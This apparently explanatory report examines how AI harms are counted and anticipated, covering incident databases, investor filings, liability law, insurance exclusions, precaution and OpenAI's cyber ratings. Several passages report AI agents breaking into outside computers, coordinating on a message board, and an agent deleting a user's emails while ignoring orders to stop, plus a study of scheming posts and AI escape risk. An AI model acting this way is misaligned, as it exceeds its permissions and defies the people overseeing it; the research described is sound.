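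Mandatory reports and press-based records can show opposite trends after the same event. Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the mandatory reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while incidents in the press-based record rose because the press covered the suspension.

The two series differ partly because the press-based record includes incidents outside California and some that were not collisions, so they would not match even if journalists missed nothing. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, although its stated dates cover only 74. These problems make the exact figures doubtful, but they would not explain why the press-based record shows no sign of a sharp fall in collisions.

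Mileage data helped less than might be expected. Incidents per million miles appeared to decline between December 2020 and November 2024, but the decline was not statistically significant. The mileage came only from California, while the incidents came from several places.

Abraham and colleagues also applied the method to 296 deepfake incidents. They introduce this as a study of fraud, but the data include other deepfakes too. Reporting has become fast, with 97.7% of incidents since 2021 entering the database within four months. Even so, Abraham and colleagues multiplied the count for the most recent month by as much as five. At that factor, one extra report adds five incidents to the estimate.

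Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adjusted for exposure, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, but the raw counts did not surge until 2023. If the adjustment is right, anyone relying on the raw counts would have noticed the change about a year late.

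But the estimate depends heavily on the choice of measure. In a more detailed version of the analysis, February to September 2025 had the most incidents of any period, at 13.2 a month, yet its adjusted risk was close to the long-run average because the tools' popularity had grown faster than incidents. Perhaps deepfakes had become less harmful per user, or GitHub stars are a poor guide to how many people use these tools. The phase was also uncertain. The standard rules put deepfakes since 2022 in the "endemic, mitigated" phase, but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk overall.

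They conclude that models like theirs cannot determine the phase alone and that a panel of experts should decide, using the models as one source of evidence. For self-driving cars, they show how someone reading the individual reports could work out when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped. This demonstration is reasonable, but they already knew the history. In a fairer test, experts would judge the phase of a harm from press reports while the official figures were still secret.

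### Estimating harm that nobody reports

Nowcasting estimates only the incidents that will eventually be recorded, because researchers measure reporting delays from incidents that were recorded. To estimate how many will never be recorded, they can compare two separate lists of incidents. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

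Suppose one database lists n1 incidents, another lists n2, and m incidents are on both. If the second database is equally likely to include any incident, the share of the first list that it contains, m / n1, should match the share of all incidents that it contains, n2 / N. Rearranging gives the estimated total:

N = n1 × n2 / m

For example, a hospital regulator might list 60 AI errors and a patients' charity 40, with 12 errors on both lists. The charity's list includes 12 of the regulator's 60 errors, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all errors, its 40 errors are a fifth of the total, which would be 200. The two lists contain 88 different errors, so 112 would be on neither.

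The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. This assumption does not hold for AI databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC collection as drawing mainly on news and trade media. Both are therefore likely to include stories from major newspapers and to miss errors that no newspaper covers.

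The result can be badly wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and newspapers cover 100 of them. One database includes 60 of those 100 and the other includes 40, with 24 in both. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the correct number of incidents covered by newspapers but leaves out the other 900.

Failing to match records of the same incident, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. In May 2024 AIAAIC listed 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). If 300 incidents were in both databases, the formula would give a total of about 2,000. If researchers recognised only 100 of those 300 matches, because the databases described the same event differently, it would give about 5,900.

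A better second list would come from a source other than the press, such as hospital records, confidential complaints or developers' logs. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would help, although lawsuits also attract journalists. Adding more lists also helps, because researchers can then check how strongly some of them depend on each other. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a method of this kind to estimate unrecorded deaths at sea, based on which of several reporting systems logged each fatal incident. Even with many lists, researchers can't detect an incident that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

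### What "it has not happened" is worth

Some feared harms have no known cases, but that absence still limits how common they can be, provided that people would have noticed them. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n. That value is the 95% upper bound on p, because if p were any higher, the chance of seeing no cases would be less than 5%.

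If a company runs an AI agent a million times and notices no break-ins, the rate is probably no higher than three per million, assuming the company would notice every break-in. If it would notice only a share s of them, the upper bound after n runs is 3/(n × s), so noticing one in 20 raises the bound to 60 per million. If customers then ran the agent 100 million times, there could be up to about 6,000 break-ins, compared with about 300 if the company would have noticed every break-in in its own runs.

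In the hypothetical asbestos factory, ignoring s leads to a severe underestimate of the risk. After 25 years, the factory had hired 2,500 people and no cancers had been seen. The simple bound gives a risk of at most 3/2,500, or 0.12%, when the true risk was 10%. Because of latency, nobody could have noticed any cases yet, so s was zero and the absence of observed cancers gave no information about the risk.

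For AI agents, s is also likely to be low in some settings. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Services Australia and the Indian organisations in CERT-In's warning did not notice theirs. A company could measure s by staging harmless break-ins without telling its security staff. If the staff noticed 10 out of 50, s would be about 20%. Real intruders may hide better than staged ones, so this estimate could be too high.

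The trials must also be independent and alike. OpenAI's agents shared messages, and hundreds joined the same attack, so a thousand harmless runs before they found the message board would have been little evidence of what they would do afterwards. Similarly, a million safe runs of last year's model don't set a bound on how often a more capable model will cause harm.

The fact that a harm has not been seen is therefore strong evidence against it if it would be obvious and has had millions of chances to occur, but weak evidence if it is a rare catastrophe. As far as anyone knows, no AI system permanently escaped human control in the roughly four years between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the end of 2026. If each year counts as one trial, and people would have noticed an escape, the exact 95% upper bound on the risk is 53% a year. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials.) Almost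 nobody believes the risk is that high, so four years without an escape rule out very little.

Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years comes to about 1% a year. It would take about 300 uneventful years to rule out a constant annual risk of 1% by waiting. Extinction would also leave nobody to notice it, so s is zero and the formula sets no limit on the risk, however long people have survived. Evidence for or against Hubinger's figure has to come from other sources, such as tests of what AI systems can do and studies of how they behave when a test goes wrong.

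## What does it mean to take a harm into account before it is recognised?

If waiting cannot settle whether a feared harm will happen, people have to decide how to treat it while they still don't know. The three ways to take it into account are to name it as possible, to make someone liable to pay for it if it happens, and to act to prevent it.

Each of these can happen without the other two. Before its booking agent failed, the invented hospital could have written in its annual report that software sometimes malfunctions, and changed nothing. A court could make the vendor compensate the two patients for a fault that nobody had mentioned or guarded against. Or the hospital could have kept enough trained clerks to book appointments by hand in case of a failure nobody could yet describe, even if no law made anyone liable for it.

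### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, must describe their material risks in regular public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. The share of large companies in the S&P 500 index that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

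In November 2026, Simeon Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings in *Whose Risks Count?* to check whether companies had named a type of AI harm before they were involved in it. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents, and the passages about AI in the filings, into the same 24 types of risk. A human coder who checked samples mostly agreed with the models. The comparison covered only 1,901 incidents, because most involved no company that files with the SEC and each incident needed filings from before and after it.

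For each incident, the study checked whether the company had named that type of risk in its current filings when the incident began. It then checked whether the company named the risk in its next regular filing, or reported the incident itself.

| Category | Named before | Named afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
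| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Two November 2024 incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show the difference. In one, the chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors about harmful AI content, so that warning covered the incident. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet named no such risk before or after, so the study counted this incident as missed.

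Companies were far more likely to name some kinds of harm than others. For system failures, which include errors, false information and security weaknesses, they had named the type of risk by the next filing in 67% of cases. For social harms, which the study defines as damage to public information, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power, they had done so in 2%. They had named the risk before the event in 62% and 1% of cases, respectively.

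Materiality probably explains most of this contrast. A filing exists to inform investors, so a harm to other people belongs in it only if it could cost the company money. Someone injured by a car's faulty driver-assistance software can sue, and Tesla had named the relevant risk in advance for 93% of its incidents. When false content makes public debate worse, millions of people are each harmed slightly, and hardly anyone has a claim against the company. Discrimination and breaches of privacy fall in between, because victims can complain or sue but often don't, and companies had named those risks in fewer than half of cases. Loss of political self-government, one of the five worst feared harms, is therefore among those that investors are least likely to read about. But the study examined companies' disclosures, not what incidents cost them, so some companies may have left out social harms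 that did threaten their profits.

Companies seem to have responded more to general alarm about AI than to their own incidents. The share of companies that named any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. When a company named a type of risk for the first time, it had had an incident of that type within the previous year in only 6% of cases. As more companies named AI risks, the share of incidents that went unmentioned fell from 68% for those in 2022 to 26% for those in the first half of 2026. For social harms, that share barely changed and was still 96% for incidents since the start of 2024.

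Naming a risk also led to little visible change. After 88% of covered incidents, the company either left its warning unchanged or reworded it without adding anything about that type of risk. The warning may then still describe something that has already happened as a possibility. The SEC has settled charges that Facebook and two other companies misled investors in this way about misused or stolen data.

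Matching by type of risk gives a company credit for even a very vague warning. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about false answers from its Bing chatbot. Almost half of the covered incidents in a sample of 94 depended on general sentences like this, so 44.5% is a generous estimate of how often companies had warned of what later happened.

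The contrast between kinds of harm also depends on how finely the study divides them. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with broader categories.

| A warning counts if it names | System failures missed | Social harms missed |
|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 33% | 98% |
| Any risk in the same one of 7 broad groups | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI at all | 20% | 33% |

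Using the seven broad groups is too lenient because a warning that chatbots make mistakes also counts as a warning about damage to public information. Companies miss social harms more often than other harms under every version, but the size of the difference varies greatly.

### Liability for harm that nobody foresaw

In Britain, the United States and countries with similar legal systems, the law of negligence requires people to take reasonable care to avoid reasonably foreseeable harm. A court asks what a sensible person in the defendant's position could have anticipated at the time, so a company cannot escape liability by failing to think about a danger. It can be liable even if it could not have foreseen the exact course of events, as long as it could have foreseen that kind of harm.

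If nobody could have foreseen a harm, the victim usually bears the cost. In 1947 two men in an English hospital were paralysed by a spinal anaesthetic. Staff had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through invisible cracks. Nobody at the time knew this could happen, and in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) the Court of Appeal ruled that the hospital had not been negligent. Lord Denning, one of the judges, wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." By 1954 doctors knew of the danger, and a hospital that stored its ampoules this way would have had to pay.

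AI systems that learn can behave in ways their developers did not expect. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) notes that the European Parliament was already worried in 2017 that ordinary liability rules would work poorly for robots acting in an "unforeseeable manner". Such behaviour becomes easier to foresee as developers gain experience. OpenAI may not have been able to predict that its agents would build a message board, but since the attack on Hugging Face, any developer that tests agents' hacking skills can foresee that they might break into an outsider's computers. A company that has publicly warned of a danger will also find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it.

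The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, requires a victim to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. It covers products, now including software, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release.

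The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds all the evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose that evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company shows otherwise.

A company has a defence if it can prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own ignorance is irrelevant if a competent specialist elsewhere could have found the defect. The relevant period can extend past the product's release for as long as the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes being able to update its software. Suppose a company launches a chatbot in 2027 with a defect that no test can detect. In 2028 a university publishes a test that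 would reveal it, and in 2029 the chatbot injures someone. If the company was still updating the chatbot, it would have trouble arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect.

Countries may remove this defence. Those that already had can keep their rules, but new exceptions must be limited to particular types of product and serve the public interest. The table applies only if the victim has proved everything else.

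| Rule | The company could have discovered the danger | Nobody could have discovered the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pays if a reasonably careful company would have discovered it | Does not pay |
| EU directive with the defence | Pays | Does not pay |
| EU directive without the defence | Pays | Pays |

A claim can still fail because the harm was recognised too late. Victims normally lose the right to claim ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, takes about 40 years to develop, so it would usually fall outside even the longer limit.

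The directive also covers only death and injury, damage to property that is not used purely for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), it includes medically recognised psychological harm for the first time, which matters for claims about chatbots and delusions. It does not compensate people who lose a job to AI or vote on the basis of false information. These omissions overlap with the harms missing from company filings.

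A second proposed European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault-based rules, including for discrimination. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The following October, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

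### Why insurers exclude AI

Most liability insurance policies don't mention AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that an ordinary policy may therefore cover harm an AI system causes, which the industry calls "silent AI" coverage. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article carried in Hindustan Times. Under such a policy, an insurer may have to pay for a harm that neither it nor its customer had imagined.

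Insurers have begun preparing to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes a business's general liability cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

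Under liability law, a court asks what people knew or could have known about a danger. These exclusions depend only on what caused the harm, so they apply equally to harms that everyone expects and harms that nobody has thought of. An insurer can therefore avoid paying for harms caused by AI without having to predict them.

Insurers are particularly worried about many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. Its average cost is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will rarely see more than 20 in one year. But if all 1,000 use the same AI model and it fails them all at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but an insurer with $50 million available would survive the first case and not the second. An Aon executive quoted by aicentral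 thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in a widely used model.

It is unclear how far the exclusions will spread. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said that insurers were still deciding which policies to change and how much to exclude. AIG, one of the largest insurers, can use Verisk's wording but told a state regulator that it had no plans to do so. Marsh, the biggest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will recommend that clients seek cover elsewhere.

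An exclusion moves the cost of a harm to the company that used AI or, if that company cannot pay, to the victim. It does not reduce the harm or cancel anyone's liability. It may also remove a reason to be careful, because insurers often charge less to customers who take precautions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how such discounts can turn good safety practices into industry standards. But an uninsured company has a strong reason to avoid mistakes it would have to pay for.

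Neither incentive works well for the worst feared harms. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to take the rest into account. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for AI errors, while insurers who specialise in AI think the largest developers may already face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit or pay damages. People can take harms on that scale into account only by acting before they happen.

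Insurers' exclusions of AI are also weak evidence that severe harm has begun. Insurers who refused to cover asbestos workers in 1918 believed those workers were already falling ill, but an insurer that excludes AI may just be unable to estimate the risk. When an insurer sets aside money for accidents nobody has reported yet, it is estimating harm it believes has already occurred.

### The case for precaution

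The precautionary principle holds that people should not wait for full proof before acting against a serious threat. A well-known version, which governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, calls for cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. One lesson the European Environment Agency drew from its case histories is to act when there are "reasonable grounds for concern". Stricter versions forbid a new technology until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

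The European Environment Agency accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer real dangers, because false alarms are easier to correct. If a government restricts a technology and further research shows it to be safe, the government can lift the restriction, and people have lost only the benefits they would have had in the meantime. If the government ignores a warning that turns out to be right, some of the damage may be permanent.

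The agency also thinks false alarms are rarer than critics say. A review of 88 alleged false alarms confirmed only four. The review started from cases that critics had already called false alarms, rather than from a representative sample of warnings, so it does not show that 95% of warnings are right. Some of the other 84 cases may also have been unresolved.

Precautions can do permanent damage too. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a strain of swine flu that it feared would cause a pandemic. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine was linked to about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and some of those patients died.

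The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalises this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation can create risks or remove protection, and so can doing nothing. A rule that forbids every step that might cause serious harm forbids both the new technology and the ban on it, so it gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks strict precaution seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. A hospital that rejects colonoscopy software for fear that its doctors will lose skill may not consider the growths the software would have helped them find.

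The objection is convincing against the strictest versions of the principle but much weaker against a version that compares the risks of acting with those of not acting. Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle for catastrophes. Defenders of precaution then have to say how likely a danger must be to justify the drawbacks of acting.

### How the answer depends on probability

Suppose a health service can start using a new AI program that reads scans now, or spend a year testing it first. Using the program during that year would save 20 lives. But it may have a hidden fault that would kill 1,000 patients before anyone noticed, and the tests would certainly find such a fault.

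| Probability of the fault | Expected deaths if used now | Lives lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 20 | Use it now |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | Wait |

In general, if C people would die because of the delay, and the fault would kill L people and has probability p, waiting is better when p × L is greater than C. Here, that means p must be above 20 / 1,000, or 2%. If the tests would find only half of such faults, p would have to exceed 4%, because waiting would prevent only half of the expected deaths. If the fault would kill a million people instead of 1,000, and the tests were certain to find it, any probability above 0.002% would justify the year's delay. Two people who agree about how likely AI systems are to fail can therefore still disagree about precaution because they have different failures in mind.

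In this example the agency's asymmetry doesn't favour waiting, because the 20 patients who die during the delay are lost as permanently as the 1,000. It would favour waiting if the delay lost people only money or convenience. The case for waiting also depends on research settling the question during the delay. If the tests could never reveal the fault, the health service would know no more after a year, and a temporary restriction could become a permanent ban.

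The calculation also gives no clear answer if experts can say only that the probability lies between 1% and 5%. Someone then has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. A precautionary rule gives it to the people who might be harmed, which may be reasonable if the possible harm is much worse than anything they would lose by waiting.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a further difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and other systems depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Sexual deepfakes partly followed this pattern, because the tools were much easier to restrict before thousands of people had copies.

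Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct after finding a mistake, and keeping alternatives available. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. A hospital that keeps its booking clerks pays for staff it may not need, but it can switch off a faulty AI agent the same day. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs only on its own computers, but not after publishing it for anyone to download.

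A developer can also release a system to a few users first and expand access if nothing goes wrong. This works for harms that appear quickly and that someone would notice, but it would not have revealed the danger of asbestos. Developers still need to judge some risks in advance, because a single use of a sufficiently dangerous system could cause a catastrophe.

### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

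OpenAI applies a form of precaution to its own models. Its Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous ability, including "High" and "Critical", and the safeguards each requires. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that could carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. A model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this, but applied the High safeguards anyway.

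OpenAI went further with Astra, its next major model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards.

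Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that, after further tests, the company now believed the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's August statement described the limits of the company's evidence, while its September statement described what the model could do. A claim like the August one depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts to break into a protected system, its success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts might succeed about 30 times. A developer with few or poor tests can rule out very little, so a precautionary rating may reflect how little the developer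 knows more than how dangerous the model is.

For Astra, the September assessment suggests that the August caution was justified, although OpenAI made both judgements itself. The biology rating is harder to assess. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from the leading models of that summer, but their trial was too small to rule out a large benefit.

The caution also had drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may misclassify legitimate activity as misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work is unrelated to security. Restricting the most powerful tools may also keep them from people who would use them to find and repair flaws. This is the kind of risk created by precaution that Sunstein has in mind. Most of these restrictions are at least easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended.

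OpenAI's ratings identify a possible harm and trigger action against it. They don't oblige the company to pay anyone, but they may affect what it has to pay later. If Astra helped someone break into a power company, OpenAI would struggle to argue in court that such an attack was unforeseeable.

These ratings describe what a model can do, so even a Critical rating doesn't show that a harm has occurred. An ability to find and exploit security flaws is a hazard, and it becomes a harm only when someone, or the model itself, uses it to do damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) likewise separates the Hugging Face attack, in which other models did damage, from the preliminary evidence about what Astra might be able to do.

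A rating also can't show that no harm has occurred. A model rated below High may already have hurt people in ways that the framework doesn't cover, such as by encouraging a user's delusions. To find out whether a model has done damage, someone has to examine what it did. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in almost two months after it happened, by searching its agents' past activity.

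## Does expecting a harm change when it happens or when it is noticed?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its agents' past runs for similar cases and found the Medicare break-in. The break-in had already happened, but without the search it might never have been noticed. Expecting a harm can also change whether it happens, by prompting people to prevent it or, more rarely, by helping to cause it.

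| | Has occurred | Has not occurred, as far as anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Widely expected | AI agents breaking into outside computers | A biological attack carried out with AI's help |
| Hardly expected | Delusions linked to chatbots | None that anyone can name |

The last cell has to stay empty, because anyone who names a possible harm has already begun to expect it.

It is unfair to score forecasters by counting the harms at the top left of such a table as their successes and those at the top right as their failures, because people who hear a forecast may act on it, which can change whether the harm happens. This scoring would be fair for eclipses, which take place whatever astronomers publish.

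### Predictions that defeat themselves

The American sociologist Robert Merton described this problem in a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. A public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes, and people may respond in ways that make it false. Merton's example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers under capitalism would grow steadily poorer. The prediction encouraged workers to organise, which in Merton's view slowed or even stopped the process Marx had predicted.

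The year 2000 computer problem is the best-known modern case. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control could fail at midnight. Governments and companies spent years checking and repairing their systems. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Midnight passed with only scattered faults, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated or invented the danger.

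Successful prevention looks like a false alarm because in both cases experts give a warning, people spend money on repairs, and nothing much happens. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the repairs, which nobody can observe once the repairs are done.

Some evidence comes from systems that nobody had repaired in time. In 1997 a grocery business in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000. In January 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results before anyone found the fault in May. So the danger was real, and even a harm that was widely expected on a known date could go unnoticed for months.

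These cases don't show how much damage the repairs prevented. The best available comparison is with countries that prepared less, such as Italy and Russia, which spent far less than the United States or Britain and suffered no serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that for most systems, waiting and repairing whatever broke would have been cheaper.

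The comparison is good evidence against the most extreme forecasts, but it probably understates what preparation achieved. Russia depended less on computers than the countries that spent the most. Countries that did little also benefited from repairs that others paid for. Suppose a country repairs none of its 1,000 faulty systems, but foreign suppliers fix 800 of them by updating software they sell everywhere, so only 200 fail. Comparing this country with one that repaired all 1,000 of its own would suggest that preparation prevents 200 failures, but 1,000 systems would have failed if nobody anywhere had prepared.

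The safeguards that AI developers added in 2025 against biological weapons may later look like a waste of money for the same reason. If every developer adopts them, there will also be no group without them for comparison.

### Finding what people look for

A search changes when a harm is noticed without changing when it began, as OpenAI's search did for Services Australia and many other organisations. It also makes the usual corrections for late reporting unreliable, because months that seemed complete gain cases that an estimate based on ordinary delays would have missed.

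People who search harder for a harm also find more of it, even if the amount of harm stays the same. In South Korea, doctors began offering cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid alongside a national cancer screening programme. By 2011 they were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the rate of 1993, as Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. Deaths from the disease hardly changed. The doctors were finding small tumours that had always been common, most of which would never have hurt anyone.

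The largest public search for misbehaving AI is similarly hard to interpret. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intend. They collected about 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, and a second scored the remaining 183,420 on a nine-point scale. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

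Many of these involved only disobedience or deception, so the researchers call the incidents "scheming-related". In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated orders to stop, much like the booking agent in the invented hospital. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, and none was catastrophic. News-based databases had missed most such cases, so the search revealed harms that other methods would not have.

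Whether misbehaviour was increasing is harder to say.

| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

Incidents grew almost three times as fast as the posts that might have contained them, so more talk about AI cannot explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no data on how much people used AI agents. If use had tripled over the period, incidents per agent would have risen to about 1.6 times their starting level, and if use had grown fivefold, incidents per agent would not have risen. The researchers also acknowledge that users may have become better at spotting and documenting this behaviour.

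Someone who expects scheming may mistake an ordinary error for it. To guard against this, the researchers instructed the second model to assume a mundane error when in doubt. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the two human reviewers' consensus slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents received a five, the lowest score that counted. That score allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility. In South Korea, researchers could check diagnoses against deaths. A comparable check for AI agents would count outcomes that people notice whether or not they are looking for them, such as the permanent loss of a company's database.

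### Watching the wrong place

Investigators who are looking for one harm have less time to look for others. The 2024 elections are a useful test because so many people made the same forecast. That January, after surveying nearly 1,500 experts, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and emphasised the part AI could play in elections. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

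The expected flood of deepfakes didn't come. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 pieces of AI-generated disinformation that spread widely during the British general election, and 11 during the French and European elections combined. They found no evidence that these had changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They thought people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related and political misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, but the independent studies broadly agree with it. None of these studies could rule out a small effect on votes.

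Other things went wrong in that year's politics. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated campaign for one candidate on TikTok. The alleged campaign relied on networks of accounts and paid influencers, not deepfakes. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. In August Donald Trump falsely claimed that a genuine photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI. People are more likely to believe such a claim when they have been told to expect fakes, so the warnings may have made it easier to dismiss real evidence.

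These examples suggest that people were looking for harm in the wrong place, but not that this is why they missed the harm that occurred. Romanian officials could have missed the TikTok campaign even if nobody had worried about deepfakes.

Evidence since 2024 is less reassuring. In the last week of Ireland's presidential campaign in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won easily, but a similar video could matter more in a close contest. The most important evidence from 2026 comes from trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which chatbots persuaded people in conversation better than expert humans did. The forecasters of 2024 were wrong about how much damage deepfakes would do that year. Their error doesn't show that AI poses no danger to elections, because most of them were not looking at persuasion by chatbots,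 the route to harm that now has the best evidence.

### False alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing people would use it to mass-produce fake news, impersonations and spam. It published a small version first, then larger ones in May and August. By August two recent graduates had built and released their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released its own full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

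OpenAI's caution probably does not explain the lack of misuse, because anyone could download the graduates' copy and no wave of abuse followed. The announcement therefore looks like a false alarm about GPT-2, but it was early as a warning about language models in general. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert propaganda campaigns that were using its much more capable models, though using them had not substantially increased any campaign's audience. Whether a warning counts as false can therefore depend on how broadly people read it, and forecasters who don't specify a system or a year can avoid being proven wrong.

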